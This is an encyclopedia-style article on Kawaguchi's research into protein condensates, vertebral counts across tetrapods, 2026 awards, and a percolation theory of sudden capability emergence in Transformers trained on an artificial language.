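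With only two directions available, finding proteins that all separate from one another is like placing points in a small area of a plane while keeping them a minimum distance apart. At the distance Adachi and Kawaguchi chose, at most six points fit. If the proteins must also condense at similar temperatures, the maximum in their example is three. In simulations, some sets of three proteins separated completely, but in all 16 sets of four, two of the proteins ended up together. This may partly reflect the choice of sequences, because Adachi and Kawaguchi could not find four in their collection for which every pair had a large positive χ.

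A real cell nucleus seems to contain more than three such phases at once. Adachi and Kawaguchi suggested that RNA, or phosphate groups that cells attach to proteins, might account for the additional phases. They tested the theory only against simulations, and called laboratory experiments on the predicted pairs a crucial next step.

### Patterns in the spines of 388 species

The third search for rules used data from museum collections, CT scans and anatomy books. In *Homeotic and nonhomeotic patterns in the tetrapod vertebral formula*, Cerbus, Hiratani and Kawaguchi (2024) counted the vertebrae in the neck, chest, lower back, pelvis and tail of 388 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Humans typically have 7, 12, 5, 5 and 4, respectively.

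Hox genes help lay out these regions in the embryo. When researchers alter these genes in mice, one type of vertebra often turns into the type next to it. If evolution had worked the same way, a species with more vertebrae in one region would tend to have fewer in the next. Biologists had firmly established this pattern only for the chest and lower back of mammals.

Cerbus and colleagues searched each branch of the evolutionary tree for weighted sums of the five counts that barely changed from species to species. They tried every combination of whole-number weights from −3 to 3, and candidates from a standard statistical method. Because a search this wide will turn up some patterns by chance, and related species resemble each other anyway, they applied a threshold and a test that allows for shared ancestry.

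Mammals showed the expected trade-off further down the spine too, although it was weak between the lower back and pelvis. Each extra pelvic vertebra went with about three fewer in the tail. Other groups mostly did not show this trade-off. In birds, the total number of vertebrae in the neck and chest rises and falls with the total in the pelvis and tail. Bats and some extinct flying dinosaurs have a similar balance. Hox genes still act in birds and amphibians, Kawaguchi told RIKEN, "but apparently they're used in a different way". The counts alone cannot show how, and Cerbus and colleagues called for genetic experiments on animals other than mammals.

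### Awards in 2026

The Nakatani Foundation (2026), which supports biomedical engineering in Japan, announced in April that Kawaguchi, Toshinori Fujie and Aya Takeoka had each won a Young Investigator award, for researchers under 45, in its third Kobe Prize. The award comes with 5 million yen and another 40 million yen for research over five years, according to Chiba University's notice of the prize. The citation traced Kawaguchi's work back to the discovery of "topological cell dynamics". At the ceremony in Kobe on 31 May, Kawaguchi said he hoped his basic research in physics would eventually contribute to medicine and engineering, as reported in PR Times' *The 3rd Kobe Prize Award Ceremony Held to Honor Researchers in BME* (2026).

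In March the Inamori Foundation had chosen Kawaguchi and Takahiro Sagawa from 35 applicants for its InaRIS fellowship, whose theme that year was nonequilibrium science. Each receives 100 million yen over ten years. Sagawa will study the topology of nonequilibrium systems. Kawaguchi's subject is the "Physical Foundations of Intelligent Matter". He uses "intelligent matter" to mean living matter that uses energy to respond and adapt to its surroundings.

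## The percolation model of sudden learning in neural networks

After using a neural network to study skin, in 2024 Kawaguchi worked with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Robert Dick and Hidenori Tanaka to study how neural networks learn. Lubana and Tanaka belonged to Harvard's CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence. Lubana also worked with Dick's department at the University of Michigan, and Tanaka at NTT Research, a laboratory in California.

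The group first presented the idea at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They called their theory "qualitative" in that version, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (2024). In August they released a longer preprint, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), with a numerical prediction and tests of it. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title at ICLR, another machine learning conference. It lists Lubana and Kawaguchi as equal contributors.

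Kawaguchi announced the preprint on Bluesky in November 2024 as a "recent collaboration". Neither that post nor the paper explains how the collaboration began. The group thank Maya Okawa, Core Francisco Park and Leni Shor at Harvard for contributions to earlier versions of the paper. According to NII, one of the Japanese grants Kawaguchi acknowledges also supported his skin and protein papers.

Kawaguchi gave his 2024 talk on phase transitions in condensates and language models at the Conference of Condensed Matter Physics. The University of Tokyo's *Decoding protein condensation* (2024) had announced his theory of condensates in July, a month before the preprint.

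### A definition of emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" as abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Other researchers used the word for almost any sudden improvement. Lubana and colleagues proposed a narrower meaning. In their definition, a capability is emergent if three conditions hold as the amount of data, the size of the network or the computation grows:

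- Performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the capability.
- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The improvement goes together with the network's learning of a regularity in the process that generates the data.

They deliberately left "regularity" informal. It can be any pattern that makes later tasks easier once the network has learned it. Syntax is one example, because a model that has learned it should get better at every task that requires coherent sentences. A test of whether the network has learned the regularity serves as an order parameter. Researchers could look at which tasks improved together in one training run, work out what those tasks share, and build a test for it. They could then use the test to estimate when to expect the same jump in another run.

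The preprint had required only "nonlinear" improvement, which almost any learning curve shows. "Discontinuous" is stricter and, taken literally, excludes one of the group's own main results, where the learning curve bends sharply but does not jump.

Complexity scientists use "emergence" in yet another sense. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a system has emergent properties when a theory with a few variables can replace a detailed description of its many parts. A jump in a test score does not meet that standard. The percolation model comes closer, because it is an attempt to predict from a single variable when a network will generalise.

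### Training a network on an artificial language

The group invented a language so that they would know exactly which regularities were in the data. They trained a small two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind GPT and most other language models, to predict the next word of sentences in this language. Each training step used 128 new sentences, so sentences almost never repeated, and the number of steps measures how much data the network had received.

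A grammar first generates a pattern of parts of speech, such as subject, verb, preposition, object. Words then fill the pattern, within limits on which words can go together. The standard version of the language has 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided equally into 10 classes. If the words were English, a man could be tall and could walk, but a telephone could not walk. The actual words are codes such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

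Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, and any entity may have any property of its class. The training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of those properties, chosen at random, so the other valid pairs never appear. A network that accepts these unseen pairs must have learned something about the class, since it cannot have memorised them.

The task was to write any valid sentence in 80% of the training examples, to put scrambled words back in order in 10%, and to write a sentence containing given words in the remaining 10%. The group averaged their results over three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run.

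The network began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, its score on the relative constraints jumped from almost zero to almost perfect. These constraints govern which subjects and objects can go with a verb. Soon afterwards, the network also improved suddenly at unscrambling and at writing sentences with given words.

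The model took much longer to learn the descriptive constraints, which govern the properties that can describe an entity. Its score at first stayed a little above the 10% expected from guessing among 10 classes, reaching about 15%. From around 10,000 steps, it rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, ending at 30–35%. Performance on unscrambling descriptive sentences started to rise a little later.

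Lubana and colleagues interpreted this last rise as a change from memorising to generalising. They calculated that a network that only memorised pairs would score about 15% after 10,000 steps. But training was meant to continue for 100,000 steps, and by the same formula memorising alone would give 25% after about 30,000, which is closer to the observed 30–35%. The formula also assumes that the network is no more likely to produce memorised pairs than others. If it is more likely to do so when generating its own sentences, memorising alone could give a higher score.

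A separate test in the preprint is better evidence of generalisation. Lubana and colleagues found that the network gave sentences that used any valid pairs almost as high a probability as sentences that used only pairs from the training data. It gave much lower probabilities to sentences that broke the constraints.

### From pairs of words to a phase transition

To explain the timing of this change, the group used percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join up as links are added to a network. Their network is a bipartite graph, in which links join only nodes of two different kinds, in this case entities and properties. A link means that the Transformer has seen that entity and property together.

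The preprint gives an example with three entities and three properties, in which the data include a walking man, a stoic man, a walking lawyer and a ringing telephone. The matrix D has a 1 for each entity and property paired in the data and a 0 for every other pair. Each entry in the product D·Dᵀ·D, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged, is the number of three-link chains between an entity and a property. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from D and the second from D·Dᵀ·D.

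| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lawyer | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Telephone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The data contain no stoic lawyer, but that cell changes from 0 to 1 because a chain connects the lawyer to walking, walking to the man, and the man to stoicism. Since lawyers and men share one property, they may share another. The cell for a ringing lawyer stays at 0, even after further multiplication by D·Dᵀ to follow longer chains, because no chain of any length connects lawyers to ringing.

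A network that reasons in this way can generalise across a class once most of the class belongs to one connected cluster. The percolation threshold is the density of links at which small clusters join into one spanning a large share of the graph. Lubana and colleagues derived the threshold with generating functions, but a simpler argument gives the same result.

Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and p the probability that any given link is present. Follow a link from an entity to a property. That property has about p|E| other links, each leading to a new entity, and each of those entities has about p|K| links to new properties. Two steps therefore multiply the number of nodes reached by p²|E||K|. If this is less than 1, the search soon dies out and the cluster is small. If it is more than 1, the search keeps spreading. The threshold is where it equals 1:

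p_c = 1/√(|E||K|)

There are |E||K| possible links, so √(|E||K|) of them are present at the threshold. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,025 links out of 16.2 million. Confining the links to 10 separate classes gives the same total.

If training adds links at a steady rate, the number of steps before the transition should be proportional to √(|E||K|). Doubling the number of properties should then delay the transition by a factor of √2. Just above the threshold, the size of the largest cluster grows in proportion to p − p_c, so it rises from zero without a jump, much as the descriptive score does.

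### How well the prediction fits

The group trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties and plotted performance against the number of steps divided by √|K|. As the theory predicts, the bends in the curves lined up for both the descriptive score and the probability that the network gave to valid descriptions, so the transition moved with an exponent of about 0.5. The result was similar with 1,800 entities and with only two classes. Adding descriptive properties did not delay the learning of grammar or of the relative constraints, so the extra words did not slow down learning in general.

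This supports the theory but does not determine the exponent precisely. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the predicted delay across the whole range was only a factor of 1.6. The group also rescaled the vertical axis in some plots, and found that exponents between 0.5 and 1 could line up the curves for one measure. The value of 0.5 depends on the assumption that the network can follow chains of any length. If it can follow only chains of three links, as in the stoic lawyer example, a similar argument gives an exponent of 2/3.

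The experiments tested how the transition moves, but not whether it occurs at the predicted density of links. Lubana and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to measure which words belong to the largest cluster inside a trained network, so they relied on test scores. They used the runs with 1,800 entities to repeat the tests on properties, but did not report whether doubling the entities delayed the transition by a factor of √2.

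Going by the paper's figures, the simple theory seems to predict the transition far too early. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, so each training step supplies roughly 32 pairs. The graph would therefore have 4,025 links after about 130 steps, but the descriptive score began its long rise at around step 10,000. Perhaps the network needs several exposures to a pair before it learns the link, but that would also change the predicted exponent, which would be 0.75 if every link took two exposures.

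Unscrambling does not fit the prediction. The point at which the network began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with the number of properties with an exponent of about 1.5, so doubling the properties would delay it by a factor of 2.8. Fitting two straight lines to each curve and taking the point where they met gave an exponent of 1.4 instead. With 1,800 entities the exponent rose to about 2. Lubana and colleagues had no explanation for these values, but suggested that the network must first learn the classes and then a procedure for using them, and that the second stage depends on the complexity of the language. Consistent with this, the rank that the network gave to valid properties during unscrambling changed with an exponent of about 0.5, even though its accuracy did not.

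Power laws also occur outside percolation. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on a variant of linear regression. They found that the time at which a network learns to draw on only a few parts of its input followed power laws.

### Whether the jumps come from the metrics

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had argued in 2023 that emergent abilities were a product of how researchers scored them. Their reasoning, as the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) outlines it, starts from the probability that a model gets a single token (a word or part of a word) right. Suppose this rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow. If a ten-token answer scores a point only when every token is right, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 35%. The score seems to jump, although the model has improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues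 could remove such jumps by giving partial credit, and could create them in familiar tasks by choosing a harsher metric.

Lubana and colleagues called this a credible claim but "certainly not the complete story". They pointed to other studies in which continuous measures changed suddenly, including one that used mean squared error. In their own experiment, the loss, a continuous measure of prediction error, fell abruptly on individual tasks at about the times the scores jumped.

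They also rejected the assumption that the loss on each token falls smoothly. The average loss over many tokens does fall smoothly, but it can hide sudden changes in the loss on a few of them. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves reported such changes in a 2024 paper.

Their other objection was that some smooth metrics do not measure progress on the task. If the right answer to a sum is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one digit wrong by one. A metric that adds up the error digit by digit gives them the same score, even though 22 is a much better answer.

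These arguments show that sudden learning can be real, at least in a small network whose training data are known exactly. The experiment also partly supports Schaeffer and colleagues. When the group scored unscrambling by the share of words in the right place, the jump after the network learned grammar was obvious, but the later jump was visible only when they enlarged the plot. They also kept the network the same size and varied the amount of data, whereas the original dispute was mostly about model size.

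### The role of chance

Later research found that chance affects whether a capability appears. Networks of the same size, trained on the same task with different random seeds, can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. The share that succeeds may grow gradually with network size. A researcher who trains only one network of each size can then see a sudden breakthrough, because one network happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed. The two groups also appear when researchers measure continuous loss, so the choice of metric does not explain them.

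That research used synthetic tasks, multiple-choice questions and tests of grammar. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports the same effect in Pythia, a public collection of language models that includes 10 versions of the same model with different random starting points. In one of the tests, the models had to copy a string of numbers.

This complicates the percolation account, in which the data alone determine when a network can generalise. In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues found little difference between their runs, with transitions mostly at similar times. But they usually had only three runs for each setting, too few to rule out a second group of runs that learns much later or not at all. A theory for large models might need to predict the probability that a capability has appeared by a given point, as well as when the data make it possible.

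### AI regulation and Kawaguchi's public statements

Lubana and colleagues gave regulation as one reason for the work. They wrote that risk-based rules for AI "assume a system's capabilities can be preemptively conjectured", citing the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, among others. If abilities appear without warning, a regulator who assesses a model before it is complete may miss them.

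They did not propose any rules, and their method is not ready for that use. They knew the regularities in the artificial language because they had put them there. For a commercial model, somebody would first have to find out which regularity a dangerous ability depends on and how much of the training data is relevant to it. The group described their aim as "primarily demonstrative" and suggested Pythia as a next step, because its developers have released copies of the models saved at many points during training.

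Kawaguchi made the remarks on regulation jointly with others. A copy of his Bluesky feed from November 2025 has no posts about regulation or AI risk. It includes his announcement of the preprint and a repost of a TED talk by the physicist Surya Ganguli about a science of intelligence that would cover both brains and machines.
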